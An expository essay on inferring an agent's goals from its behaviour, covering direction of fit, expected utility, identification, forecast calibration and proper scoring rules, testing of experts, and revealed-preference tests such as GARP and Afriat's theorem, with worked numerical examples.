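# Inferring goals from behaviour: why beliefs can be checked against the world and goals cannot

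## What the observer is trying to find out

Inferring goals from behaviour means using what an agent does to work out what it is trying to bring about. The agent can be a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. Economists do this when they use purchases to estimate what buyers want, and philosophers of mind take up the problem when they ask what makes it true that somebody has one desire rather than another. In both cases the observer sees the act but not the belief and the goal that together produced it.

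A man leaves his house with an umbrella. He may expect rain and want to stay dry, or he may expect fierce sun and want shade. He probably doesn't expect sun and care only about staying dry, because then he would have no reason to carry the umbrella. But several combinations of belief and goal would still explain what he did, and seeing him do the same thing tomorrow in the same conditions would not rule any of them out.

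### Attribution and assessment

Attribution is working out which belief and which goal the man has. Assessment is judging whether the belief, or the goal, is correct. An observer can easily do one without the other. A neighbour who has talked to the man can know that he expects rain without knowing whether rain is coming, and a meteorologist can know that the day will stay dry without knowing what the man expects.

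Suppose the man expects rain and also wishes for it, because his garden is parched. The day stays dry. The weather shows that his belief was false and leaves his wish unfulfilled, but it gives nobody a reason to say he wished for the wrong thing. A ground truth is a fact, independent of the agent, against which an observer can score an attitude. The weather is a ground truth for the man's forecast but not for his wish. There is an old dispute, usually traced to Hume, about whether anything else could show a goal to be mistaken.

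The claim that events cannot refute a goal applies only to wants that do not depend on the agent's beliefs, which Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, calls "intrinsic values". The man also wants to have his umbrella with him, but that want depends on his forecast, so a dry day undercuts it.

Assessing an act is a further matter. The course text *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* separates how an agent should act, given its beliefs and goals, from what it should believe and desire. In one of its exercises, a doctor recommends vaccinating an infant against smallpox, knowing that about one child in a million dies from the vaccination, and the infant dies. The recommendation was wrong given what happened but right given what the doctor knew, and the death does not show that she misjudged the risk or had a bad aim. Decision theory, the formal study of choice,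 mostly confines itself to whether an agent's attitudes are consistent with one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, the normative theory sets aside the more substantial questions about appropriate desires and reasonable beliefs.

A parallel claim about attribution is harder to defend. People sometimes say that an observer can find out what an agent believes more easily than what it wants, because beliefs tend to follow facts that the observer can also look up.

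### Direction of fit

The difference between the forecast and the wish is usually called direction of fit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes direction of fit as the common way to distinguish belief-like attitudes (believing, suspecting, expecting) from desire-like ones (desiring, wishing, hoping). Belief-like attitudes have a mind-to-world direction of fit, and desire-like attitudes have a world-to-mind direction.

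The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave the standard example in 1957. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if both say butter and the man bought margarine, the detective's list is wrong and should be corrected, while the man's mistake is in what he bought, and rewriting his list would not fix it. In their relation to the world, beliefs are like the detective's list and goals are like the shopping list.

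In 1994, Michael Smith tried to turn this picture into a difference in how beliefs and desires behave. On his account, a belief that something is so tends to disappear when things appear otherwise to the person, whereas a desire that it be so tends to persist and to dispose the person to bring it about. If that were right, an observer could tell the two apart by confronting the agent with contrary appearances and seeing whether the attitude survives.

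Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, show that the test fails for both beliefs and desires. An experienced driver on a hot, dry road sees what look like puddles but has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. Sue, a fair-weather fan, wants the 49ers to win, but her desire disappears once she sees them losing, much as a belief would. Smith could reply that the agent must accept the contrary perception as accurate. But accepting a perception as accurate is already a belief, so the test would then use the notion it was meant to define. On a normative version of the account, a belief ought to be held only if it is true, while a desire is proper either way. Sobel and Copp similarly object that this version assumes the distinction between being true and being merely satisfied, which it was supposed to explain.

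These are good objections to defining belief and desire by direction of fit. They do little to weaken the claim that the two are assessed differently, since Sobel and Copp themselves accept that desires cannot be true or false, only satisfied or not. The objections matter more for attributing attitudes to an agent, because its reaction to contrary evidence depends on what else it believes, for instance about mirages. An observer therefore cannot tell from the reaction alone whether the attitude is a belief or a desire.

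### Credences, utilities and choices

The standard model of choice makes the dependence between beliefs and goals precise. It lists the acts available to the agent, the possible states of the world, and the outcome of each act in each state. A credence is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the agent believes that a state is the actual one. A utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, utility covers everything that motivates the agent, from bodily cravings to moral principles, so the model does not assume that the agent is selfish.

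The expected utility of an act A is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by the credences in the states that lead to them:

EU(A) = Cr(S₁) · U(O₁) + Cr(S₂) · U(O₂) + … + Cr(Sₙ) · U(Oₙ)

Cr(S₁) is the credence in the first state, and U(O₁) is the utility of A's outcome in that state. The text's example is a person who finds a mushroom that is either a delicious paddy straw or a poisonous death cap.

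| | Paddy straw (credence 0.8) | Death cap (credence 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Eat | satisfied (+1) | dead (−100) |
| Don't eat | hungry (−1) | hungry (−1) |

Eating has an expected utility of 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · (−100) = −19.2. Not eating has an expected utility of −1 whichever mushroom it is. The model's central assumption is that a rational agent chooses an act with the greatest expected utility, so this person leaves the mushroom alone, even though it is probably harmless. This assumption covers which act the agent chooses, but not how the agent chooses it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* stresses that habits and rules of thumb can lead to the same acts without any calculation. An observer can therefore attribute a utility function, meaning a full set of such numbers, to an agent that has never used one.

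The numbers are partly a matter of convention. If we double every utility in the table and add 10, being satisfied is worth 12, hunger 8 and death −190. Eating then has an expected utility of −28.4 and not eating has 8, so the choice is the same. In general, because the credences add up to 1, multiplying all utilities by a positive number x and adding a number y turns every expected utility EU into x · EU + y, which leaves the order of the acts unchanged. Elliott therefore treats two sets of utilities related in this way as the same set, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings describe one temperature. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so it is meaningless to say that death is a hundred times worse than hunger in the table. But rescaling preserves the ratios between differences, so the drop from hunger to death is 49.5 times the drop from satisfaction to hunger on both scales.

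The person's choice depends on how large the utilities are, as well as how the outcomes rank. If death had a utility of −5 and the other numbers in the table stayed the same, the ranking would not change, but eating would have an expected utility of −0.2 and the person would eat.

### Policies and reward functions

A single choice is often too small a unit, because agents act repeatedly and each act changes the situation for the next. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation the agent might meet, such as taking the umbrella when the sky is grey and otherwise leaving it at home. An observer who watches for one morning sees only the action the policy assigns to that morning's situation.

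For such agents, computer scientists usually express the goal as a reward function. This puts a number on each situation, or on each situation together with the action taken in it, and the model treats the agent as maximising the sum of these numbers over time, with later ones counting for less:

R₀ + δR₁ + δ²R₂ + …

R₀ is the reward now, R₁ the reward one step later, and δ a discount factor between 0 and 1. With δ at 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away adds 8.1 to the sum. A utility function of this form takes far fewer numbers to specify than an arbitrary one. If the world can be in any of 100 states at each step, there are 100¹⁰ possible histories of ten steps, and a utility function could in principle give each of them its own number. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that a discounted sum needs only 100 values and the discount factor. Using this form assumes that the agent's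 goals really do add up over time in this way.

### What it means for data to identify a goal

Econometricians, who fit statistical models to economic behaviour, have the most developed vocabulary for what can and cannot be learned from data. Koopmans (1949) divided inference into two steps. The investigator first infers the statistical pattern that produced the observations, then uses that pattern to infer the quantities that explain the behaviour. More observations improve the first step, but the second can fail even when the pattern is perfectly known, which is the identification problem. Lewbel (2019), in *The Identification Zoo*, surveys more than two dozen terms for identification and finds that they share the idea that a quantity is identified when the observable population that generates the data determines it uniquely.

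Dufour and Hsiao (2006), in *Identification*, give a simple example of unknown values that data cannot identify. Suppose that the average of an observable quantity equals the difference between two unknown numbers, μ₁ − μ₂. Enough data will establish that the average is, for example, −4. But infinitely many pairs have that difference, including 2 and 6, and 10 and 14, and more data of this sort will not show which pair is correct. An assumption from outside the data can settle the question. If the investigator has reason to believe that μ₂ is three times μ₁, the numbers must be 2 and 6, though this answer is only as good as the assumption. The failure can also be partial, since the data in this example still identify how widely the observable quantity varies.

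A goal is identified when only one goal is consistent with the agent's behaviour and the stated assumptions. Choices never determine the zero and unit of utility, so utility functions that differ only in those count as the same goal. If more than one goal remains, the goal is underdetermined.

### Why attribution is disputed

The observer of the mushroom picker has to work backwards through the expected utility formula, from the picker's act to her credences and utilities. If the observer knows her utilities, her refusal to eat shows that her credence in a paddy straw is at most about 0.98, the point at which eating and not eating are equally good. If the observer instead knows that her credence is 0.8, and knows her utilities for satisfaction and hunger, her refusal shows that her utility for death is −9 or lower. An observer who knows neither her credences nor her utilities learns only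 which combinations of the two would make refusing at least as good as eating. For example, she might be sure that the mushroom is harmless but dislike the taste.

More choices would narrow this down, but Elliott, developing an argument of David Lewis, holds that even complete information about an agent's choices and sensory evidence would leave much about its beliefs and values undetermined. For example, suppose the world could be in one of three ways that differ neither in what the agent does nor in what it perceives. One interpretation gives them credences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and values of 3, 6 and 9. Another gives them credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0 and values of 7, 7 and 5. In both, the credences add up to 0.6 and the average value, weighted by credence, is 7. Because no act or piece of evidence separates the three possibilities, the two interpretations predict the same choices, even though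 the agent rules out the third possibility on the second interpretation and thinks it the most likely on the first.

Beliefs are as hard to attribute as goals here, contrary to the claim that they are easier. Defenders of that claim can point out that the observer often knows what evidence the agent has had. If the man with the umbrella has just read a forecast of rain, he presumably expects rain. Lewis proposed a similar principle of charity, on which an interpreter assigns beliefs that would be rational given the agent's evidence. But *Radical interpretation and decision theory* (2021) objects that the interpreter must then already know what the agent took the evidence to be, and how likely the agent thought rain would be given that evidence. A man who distrusts the forecaster may read the same forecast and expect sun.

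Lewis and Donald Davidson both thought that an interpreter who began with only the physical facts about a person could in principle work out what that person believes and wants, given suitable constraints of this kind. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* argues that no existing decision theory can deliver this result. Davidson accepted that some indeterminacy would remain, and compared it to the choice between Fahrenheit and Centigrade. The comparison works well for the zero and unit of utility but not for the umbrella, because expecting rain and expecting sun are different states of mind that lead to different behaviour once the man has to decide whether to water his garden.

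The asymmetry between beliefs and goals is clear when an observer assesses them, but it is open to dispute when the observer attributes them to an agent, because it then depends on what the observer may assume about that agent. The observer can begin by checking the agent's beliefs against events, where ground truth exists. The next questions are whether the agent's choices fit any goal, how to separate its goals from its beliefs, and what changes when it acts in sequence or makes mistakes. The observer can then ask what further evidence to seek and whether a goal, once attributed, can be mistaken. Combining the goals of several agents is a separate problem that arises only after the observer has inferred those goals.

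## Checking beliefs against what happens

An agent's beliefs are easiest to assess when it states them honestly as probabilities. When a weather forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain, the observer knows what she believes and only has to judge whether she is right. Inferring her belief from her bets would be harder, because a bet also depends on what the prize is worth to her if it rains. But even when her belief is known, one day's weather is little evidence of whether she is right. It can prove her forecast wrong only if she said 0% or 100%. If she says 25% and it rains, her forecast may still have been good.

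### Calibration

The usual remedy is to look at many forecasts together. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she said 70%, about 40% of the days for which she said 40%, and so on for every number she uses. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, take this definition from the statistician Philip Dawid and illustrate it with Philip Tetlock's study of political and economic pundits. Between 1985 and 2005, optimistic pundits gave probabilities of 65% to rosy scenarios that happened only 15% of the time. Pessimists did worse, giving 70% to bleak scenarios that happened about 12% of the time.

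Calibration is a weak standard, however. Suppose that rain and dry weather alternate, with rain on every odd day. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first is any help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, use this example to argue that observers should test experts by the Brier score. This is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome:

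B = [(r₁ − x₁)² + (r₂ − x₂)² + … + (rₙ − xₙ)²] / n

Here r₁ is the probability of rain the forecaster announced for the first day, and x₁ is 1 if it rained that day and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. The first forecaster scores 0 and the second 0.25.

The score splits into two parts, B = K + R, both computed by grouping days with the same forecast into a bin. The calibration score K is the average squared distance between each day's forecast and the actual frequency of rain in its bin. The refinement score R is the average variance of the weather within the bins, so it is low when the days in each bin have similar weather. Foster and Hart regard a low refinement score as the mark of expertise. Suppose it rains on every odd day and no even day. A forecaster who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days is badly calibrated, with K = 0.0625, but R = 0 because the weather within each bin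 is always the same. Her total of 0.0625 is lower, and therefore better, than the 0.25 of a calibrated forecaster who always says 50%.

### Rewarding honest forecasts

Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the United States Weather Bureau, proposed a score for probability forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). Forecasters could get better scores under existing verification systems by announcing something other than what they expected, and he wanted a score that gave them no reason to do so. A scoring rule assigns a number to each combination of a forecast and an outcome. It is proper if a forecaster can never expect a better score by announcing a probability other than her own, and strictly proper if she always expects a worse score by doing so.

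The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof is short. Suppose that the forecaster believes the probability of rain is p and announces r. She expects a penalty of (1 − r)² with probability p and of r² with probability 1 − p, which makes

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = r² − 2pr + p = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on what she announces. The term (r − p)² is zero if she announces p and positive otherwise, so she does best only by reporting honestly.

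Some scoring rules reward a forecaster for exaggerating her confidence. One is the linear score, which equals the probability she gave to whatever happened. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that it is improper despite its intuitive appeal. A forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 70% expects a score of 0.7 · 0.7 + 0.3 · 0.3 = 0.58 if she reports 70%, but 0.7 if she reports 100%.

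The proof for the Brier score assumes that the forecaster wants only to keep her average penalty low. If her employer blames her more for unannounced storms than for false alarms, she has a reason to overstate the chance of rain under any scoring rule. So even this method of checking beliefs relies on an assumption about her goals.

### Two forecasters compared

Forecaster A says 70% every day and forecaster B says 40% every day. Over ten days, it rains on seven.

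| | Penalty on each of 7 rainy days | Penalty on each of 3 dry days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (70%) | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| B (40%) | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

Both put all ten days in a single bin, so they have the same refinement score of 0.21. The difference of 0.09 between them is B's calibration score, (0.7 − 0.4)². Neither has any skill at telling one day from another. Brier's paper includes ten real forecasts by someone who did. It rained on three of those days, and the forecaster scored 0.19, whereas announcing 30% every day would have scored 0.42. (Brier added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his figures are twice those of the formula above.)

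The observer can also compare how probable each forecaster made the actual weather. If we treat the days as independent, A gave this sequence of seven rainy and three dry days a probability of 0.7⁷ · 0.3³, or about 0.00222, and B gave it 0.4⁷ · 0.6³, or about 0.00035. The ratio of these probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, favours A by about 6.3 to 1. An observer who began by thinking that one of the two was right, with equal chances for each, should now be about 86% confident in A. If it rains on 70 of 100 days, the ratio is about 6.3¹⁰, or about 10⁸ to 1.

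A comparison over only ten days can be misleading. B would have had the better Brier score if it had rained on five days or fewer, which happens about 15% of the time even if the chance of rain really is 70% each day. Over 100 days, the probability that B comes out ahead by luck falls below one in a thousand. Both must also forecast the same days. Gneiting and Raftery point out that scores from different places or seasons reflect how predictable the weather was as well as the forecaster's skill, so a mediocre forecaster in a desert may outscore an excellent one on a stormy coast.

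No forecast can improve on the true probability under any proper rule, but proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently. Suppose that it rains on one day in a hundred. A forecaster who says 0% every day has a Brier score of 0.01, which is better than the 0.046 of one who says 20% every day. The logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper, is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. It ranks these two the other way round, because the first gave rain a probability of zero and so scores minus infinity when it rains.

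In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) examine how far such disagreement goes among rules with bounded penalties. A forecaster who is calibrated by the quadratic measure is calibrated by all of them, but two perfectly calibrated forecasters can rank differently under different rules, because the rules weigh refinement differently. They also show that any decision based on a forecast generates a proper rule, with the utility lost by acting on the forecast as the penalty. So events can show that both forecasters are imperfect, but which of them is more useful may depend on what the user of the forecasts wants.

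### Merging of opinions

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that, under one condition, two agents who watch the same events will come to agree about the future. Let P and Q be the probabilities that the agents initially give to everything that could happen in an endless sequence of days. Both agents update by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. The condition is that any event with zero probability under P also has zero probability under Q. If it holds, then with probability 1 according to Q, the largest difference between the two agents' probabilities for any future event shrinks to zero. If the condition also holds in the other direction, the agents agree on which events are possible, and each is certain that their opinions will merge.

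QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture from an online course in quantitative economics, gives the full proof, which tracks the likelihood ratio between the two agents from day to day. The condition ensures that this ratio converges, and under Q its limit is positive with probability 1. At any time, the remaining disagreement about the future equals half the expected size, under P, of the ratio's remaining change, divided by the ratio's current value. The disagreement therefore shrinks to zero as the ratio converges.

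Forecasters A and B do not meet the condition. A is certain that it will rain on 70% of days in the long run, and B is certain that it will rain on 40%, so each rules out the frequency the other expects. Neither learns anything from the weather, so their forecasts for tomorrow will always differ by 30 percentage points. An observer who starts out giving both views some probability can learn from the weather, and if A is right, her forecasts will merge with A's.

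QuantEcon simulates two more flexible agents who watch a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. The sceptic initially gives heads a probability of about 11%, and the optimist about 89%. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by about one percentage point. A different theorem guarantees this convergence, because the Blackwell–Dubins condition, which even open-minded agents can easily violate, does not hold here. Both agents spread their initial beliefs smoothly over all possible biases of the coin, so they give zero probability to a long-run frequency of exactly 65%.

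Even when the condition holds, the theorem puts no limit on how long agreement takes. In 80 further simulations that satisfied it, the average disagreement about the whole future after 2,000 tosses was still 0.30, on a scale from 0 to 1. Disagreement shrank most slowly for coins that almost never landed heads, because the optimist had initially given such coins very little probability. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, explain that if Q is the process that actually produces the weather, then P's forecasts eventually become accurate. But two agents who both rule out the true process may agree with each other and still be wrong.

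### Why the theorem does not extend to goals

In Bayes' rule, an observation changes the odds between two hypotheses only through the likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

In the example of the forecasters, even odds become 6.3 to 1 because A and B gave different probabilities to the same ten days. A goal assigns no probabilities. Suppose that a gardener assigns a utility of 10 to rain and 0 to dry weather, and that his neighbour, who is planning a picnic, assigns 0 to rain and 10 to dry weather. These utilities are compatible with rain on every day of the year or on none, so there is no likelihood ratio to calculate and the proof of the theorem does not apply. Even if the two shared every belief and observed the same weather for a century, they could still want opposite things.

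Assuming that whatever the gardener wants tends to happen would give his goal a likelihood. That assumption is a belief, though, and a run of dry days would be evidence against it but not against his wish for rain. Experience does change what people want, and people who live through the same events may come to want the same things, but Bayes' rule does not imply that they will.

Watching the gardener can still help us infer what he wants, because some acts are more probable than others if he wants rain, given assumptions about what he believes and how he chooses.

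### Passing a test without knowing anything

The case for checking beliefs also has a weakness, because a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass a calibration test, whatever the weather turns out to be. Foster and Vohra proved this in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) by treating forecasting as a game in which an opponent called Nature picks the weather. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, Nature can defeat him, for example by sending rain whenever he announces a chance of rain below 50% and dry weather otherwise. But if he chooses his forecasts partly at random, and Nature cannot foresee the result of each draw, he can bring his probabilities as close as he likes to the observed frequencies.

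The proof in their 2011 survey uses the minimax theorem of game theory. If the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy that Nature might announce in advance, including random ones, then he also has a single random strategy that does well against all of them. He does have a good reply to each, because if he knew the odds of each possible sequence of weather, he could calculate the chance of rain for each day and announce it, rounded to one of a fixed list of values. Those forecasts would be calibrated, apart from a small rounding error. So he has a random strategy that keeps him nearly calibrated without knowing the odds.

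Stricter tests do little to expose an ignorant forecaster. An observer might check calibration separately on odd days, on days after rain, or on days that fit any other pattern a computer program could pick out. Foster and Vohra report that an ignorant forecaster can pass all of these checks at once in the long run. They also describe a more general theorem by Alvaro Sandroni, which covers any test that reaches a verdict after a fixed number of days. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass the test with a probability of, say, at least 95%, then a forecaster who knows nothing can pass it with the same probability. Keeping the test secret does not prevent this, because the ignorant forecaster can prepare for a random mixture of all the tests he might face.

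The ignorant forecaster's announcements really are calibrated, so an observer cannot conclude from calibration alone that a forecaster knows anything about the weather. This problem arises when the forecaster is willing to announce whatever will pass the test. Pomatto and colleagues note that an observer can always test an honestly reported opinion by choosing an event that the opinion makes very improbable and rejecting the opinion if that event occurs.

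### Comparing forecasters with each other

A calibration test cannot distinguish the two forecasters of alternating weather, but comparing their likelihoods can. After ten days, the forecaster who alternated between 100% and 0% had given the actual sequence of weather a probability of 1, while the one who always said 50% had given it a probability of 1 in 1,024.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008) turned this kind of comparison into a general test. If one of two experts knows the true probabilities, the test identifies which one, to any desired degree of precision, within a fixed, finite time. The tester does not need to know the true probabilities. Al-Najjar and Weinstein trace the trouble with testing a single expert to the fact that a lottery over possible weather processes is also a weather process. Choosing the process at random therefore doesn't make the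 test harder for a lone forecaster, who can always prepare for the mixture. That preparation is no longer good enough when a rival knows which process the lottery picked. Feinberg and Stewart's *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (2008) proposed another comparative test, which checks whether each expert is calibrated given what the others predicted. An expert who knows the true probabilities is guaranteed to pass it, whatever the others do.

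I find this a convincing reply

 to Sandroni's theorem, though it depends on having an informed expert to compare with. If neither expert knows the true probabilities, the comparison can still favour one of them, but doing better than a poor rival is not the same as being right. And if an uninformed expert's forecasts stay close to the informed expert's, no test will separate them quickly, although in that case it hardly matters to anyone who uses the forecasts.

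A tester who has her own prior beliefs can sometimes tell informed experts from uninformed ones without a second expert. Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, showed that if she assigns suitable prior probabilities to the processes that might govern the weather, then according to those probabilities a likelihood test will probably separate the two. However, the test rejects informed experts in cases where she would quickly have learned the true probabilities herself. Pomatto and colleagues obtain a similar result by restricting which opinions an expert may announce. A strategic expert who may announce any coherent opinion can pass every test that honest experts expect to pass, but some tests can expose him if experts may announce only opinions for which the Blackwell–Dubins theorem holds.

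Outscoring an expert does not require knowledge of the weather either. Foster and Hart describe a procedure that replaces each of an expert's forecasts with the frequency of rain on the earlier days for which she made the same forecast. If B always forecasts 40% and it rains on 70% of days, the corrected forecasts soon approach 70%, which lowers the long-run Brier score from 0.30 to 0.21. The procedure removes the expert's calibration error and keeps whatever skill she has at telling wetter days from drier ones.

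### One-off events and unobservable matters

All these methods work best with long series of forecasts. Many beliefs concern events that happen once, such as the result of a particular election, and Foster and Vohra point out that the ordinary definition of calibration is meaningless if no forecast is repeated. A single outcome still provides some evidence. If A gives a candidate a 70% chance, B gives her 40% and she wins, the likelihood ratio favours A by 1.75 to 1, which would persuade few people who had favoured B. The observer can pool many one-off forecasts by the same person, as Tetlock did with his pundits, to get a good measure of how far to trust that person's probabilities in general. However, a pundit with an excellent record may still have been badly wrong about this election.

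Other beliefs concern matters that nobody can observe. Suppose two people disagree about whether it rained on a certain hill on a certain day ten thousand years ago, and the weather that day left no trace. Both give the same probabilities to everything anyone will ever see, so the likelihood ratio between them stays at 1 and their disagreement can last indefinitely. In practice, this is much like the position of the gardener and his neighbour. But there is a ground truth about whether it rained on the hill, so one of the two is mistaken, even though nobody can find out which.

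### Rival theories that fit the data

Scientific theories raise the same problem on a larger scale. Philosophers say that evidence underdetermines a theory when a rival theory fits the evidence equally well. Sometimes the rivals agree only about the observations made so far. The theory that it rains on 70% of days fits a century of records as well as the theory that it rains on 70% of days until next January and 40% afterwards. The weather after January will distinguish these two, but one can always construct another rival that departs from the first theory at a later date. Foster and Vohra explain Sandroni's theorem in the same way, saying that a test that stops after a fixed number of days cannot check what two forecasts imply for later days.

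In other cases, the rival theories predict the same result for every possible observation. Newton accepted that his mechanics could not distinguish a solar system at rest from one moving at a constant velocity. Bayes' rule then leaves the odds between the two theories unchanged. Scientists who prefer one of them usually cite its simplicity or how much it explains. Scientific realists, who hold that there is reason to believe in the unobservable things that successful theories describe, count these qualities as evidence. Their critics reply that a simpler theory need not be more likely to be true. Either way, the preference comes from outside the data, much as Dufour and Hsiao's two unknown numbers could be determined only with an added assumption.

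Events can therefore check a belief to the extent that it and its rivals imply different probabilities for something people will observe. For daily rain, this check is enough to settle the dispute between A and B within a few months. It is weaker for one-off events and fails for theories that make identical predictions. An observer can then judge between the theories only by prior probabilities and standards such as simplicity. Even then, the rival beliefs are conflicting claims about how things are, so at most one of them is true, whereas the gardener's wish for rain and his neighbour's wish for sun are not claims about how things are.

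## Testing whether choices fit any goal

The weather cannot show that the gardener is wrong to wish for rain, but an observer who doesn't yet know what an agent wants can still check whether any goal would account for all the agent's choices. Economists developed an exact test for this, mostly for shoppers, because a record of prices and purchases also shows what else the shopper could have bought for the same money.

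### Samuelson's proposal

Economists once explained purchases by utility, which they thought of as an amount of satisfaction in the buyer's mind, though nobody could measure it. By the 1930s many theorists assumed only that buyers rank bundles of goods and that the ranking has certain properties, for instance that the more pears a person has, the fewer apples they will give up for another. In 1938, Paul Samuelson objected that utility explained nothing once it had lost its psychological meaning. If we say a woman buys pears because they have more utility for her, our only evidence for that is that she buys them.

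Samuelson proposed to drop utility and start from prices and purchases. If a shopper buys one bundle when she could have afforded another, her choice reveals that she prefers the bundle she bought. His main postulate, which economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that she never buys the other bundle when she could have afforded the first. Anyone with her receipts and the price lists can check this without asking her anything.

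In 1950, Hendrik Houthakker showed that a buyer who satisfies a stronger axiom than Samuelson's, one that also covers chains of choices, acts as if she were maximising a utility function. Samuelson took this as a vindication, although it meant that his theory was equivalent to the one he had wanted to replace. His proposal still gave economists a way to test from purchases alone whether a buyer acts as if she had a stable goal.

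### From the weak axiom to the generalised axiom

Comparing bundles two at a time can miss a conflict. Suppose a shopper has 2 to spend each day and buys a single piece of fruit:

| | Apple | Pear | Plum | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | 1 | 3 | an apple |
| Tuesday | 3 | 2 | 1 | a pear |
| Wednesday | 1 | 3 | 2 | a plum |

On Monday a shopper chooses an apple over a cheaper pear, on Tuesday a pear over a cheaper plum, and on Wednesday a plum over a cheaper apple. The third fruit is always too expensive, so she never reverses a preference between two fruits, and her choices satisfy the weak axiom. But no ranking of the three fruits fits all her choices.

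The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, catches such cycles. Let p · x be the cost of bundle x at prices p, and suppose that the shopper buys xₜ at prices pₜ on day t. Her choice directly reveals a preference for xₜ over xₛ, the bundle she bought on day s, if she could have afforded xₛ on day t:

pₜ · xₛ ≤ pₜ · xₜ

A chain of these comparisons reveals a preference for the bundle at its start over the bundle at its end. As Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, defines it, the axiom requires that whenever the record reveals a preference for xₜ over xₛ, directly or through a chain, xₜ was no cheaper than xₛ on the day she bought xₛ:

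pₛ · xₜ ≥ pₛ · xₛ

The generalised axiom is less strict about ties than the weak axiom. Suppose apples and pears cost 1 each on both days, and someone who finds them interchangeable buys one apple and four pears today, then four apples and one pear tomorrow. These choices violate the weak axiom but not the generalised one, and a utility function that counts pieces of fruit fits both purchases.

### Afriat's theorem

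Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite record of purchases satisfies the generalised axiom if and only if some increasing utility function fits it. A utility function fits if each bundle the shopper bought has at least as much utility as any other she could have afforded that day. It is increasing if more of any good always gives more utility. Andrews points out that the test therefore uses all the relevant information in the data, so if a shopper passes, no other test of the same purchases can rule out such a goal.

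The proof that a goal exists also shows how to construct one. If the record satisfies the axiom, there are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that, for every pair of days,

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ(pₜ · xₛ − pₜ · xₜ)

Here uₜ is the utility of the bundle from day t, and λₜ is roughly the utility of a little more money that day. To find the utility of any bundle x, we calculate uₜ + λₜ(pₜ · x − pₜ · xₜ) for each day and take the smallest result. A bundle she could have afforded on day t gets at most uₜ, because the term in brackets is zero or negative. The bundle she bought gets exactly uₜ, because the inequalities ensure that no other day gives a smaller result. So she could not have afforded a better bundle that day.

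The constructed function is also continuous and concave. A concave function values a mixture of two bundles at least as highly as the corresponding average of their utilities. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) calls it remarkable that so weak a condition guarantees a utility function with such strong properties. If any increasing utility function fits a finite record of purchases from ordinary budgets, that record therefore cannot show that the shopper's goal lacks these properties. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys modified versions of the axiom that test for further properties.

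The test depends on the requirement that more is better. Without it, a utility function with the same value everywhere would fit every record, because a shopper who is indifferent between all bundles might buy anything. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) notes that utility maximisation implies the generalised axiom only under some condition of this kind, though it is enough for every bundle to have a better one close to it. The test therefore assumes something about what the shopper wants.

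### Two purchase records

Clara and Tom shop for apples and pears, and the prices are the same for both of them. On Monday an apple costs 1 and a pear 2, and on Tuesday an apple costs 2 and a pear 1.

| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Clara | 1 apple, 4 pears (spends 9) | 4 apples, 1 pear (spends 9) |
| Tom | 4 apples, 1 pear (spends 6) | 1 apple, 4 pears (spends 6) |

Clara buys mostly whichever fruit is more expensive that day. On Monday, she spent 9 on one apple and four pears. Four apples and one pear would have cost only 6, and with the other 3 she could have bought one more of each fruit. If more is better, she must value one apple and four pears above four apples and one pear. On Tuesday, she bought four apples and one pear, although one apple and four pears would have cost only 6, less than she spent. By the same reasoning, she must value the two bundles in the opposite order.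 No increasing utility function can rank them both ways, so her choices fail the test.

Tom makes the same purchases the other way round, and his record passes. On each day, the bundle he bought on the other day would have cost 9, and he spent only 6. His choices therefore reveal no direct ranking of the two bundles, and nothing in the record can conflict. With a for the number of apples and b for the number of pears, each of these utility functions fits:

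| Utility function | 4 apples, 1 pear | 1 apple, 4 pears |
|---|---|---|
| √a + √b | 3 | 3 |
| the smaller of a + 2b + 1 and 2a + b | 7 | 6 |
| the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b + 1 | 6 | 7 |

So Tom may prefer either bundle or be indifferent between them, and we can't tell which from his two purchases. According to *Revealed Price Preference*, a record reveals a preference for one bundle over another exactly when every utility function that fits the record ranks them that way.

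The record does limit what he can do next if his goal stays the same. Suppose both fruits cost 1 and he has 5 to spend. Buying five apples would mean choosing them over four apples and a pear. But on Monday he chose four apples and a pear when five apples would have cost 5, less than he spent. The same reasoning rules out five pears, so any increasing utility function that fits his record has him buying between one and four apples.

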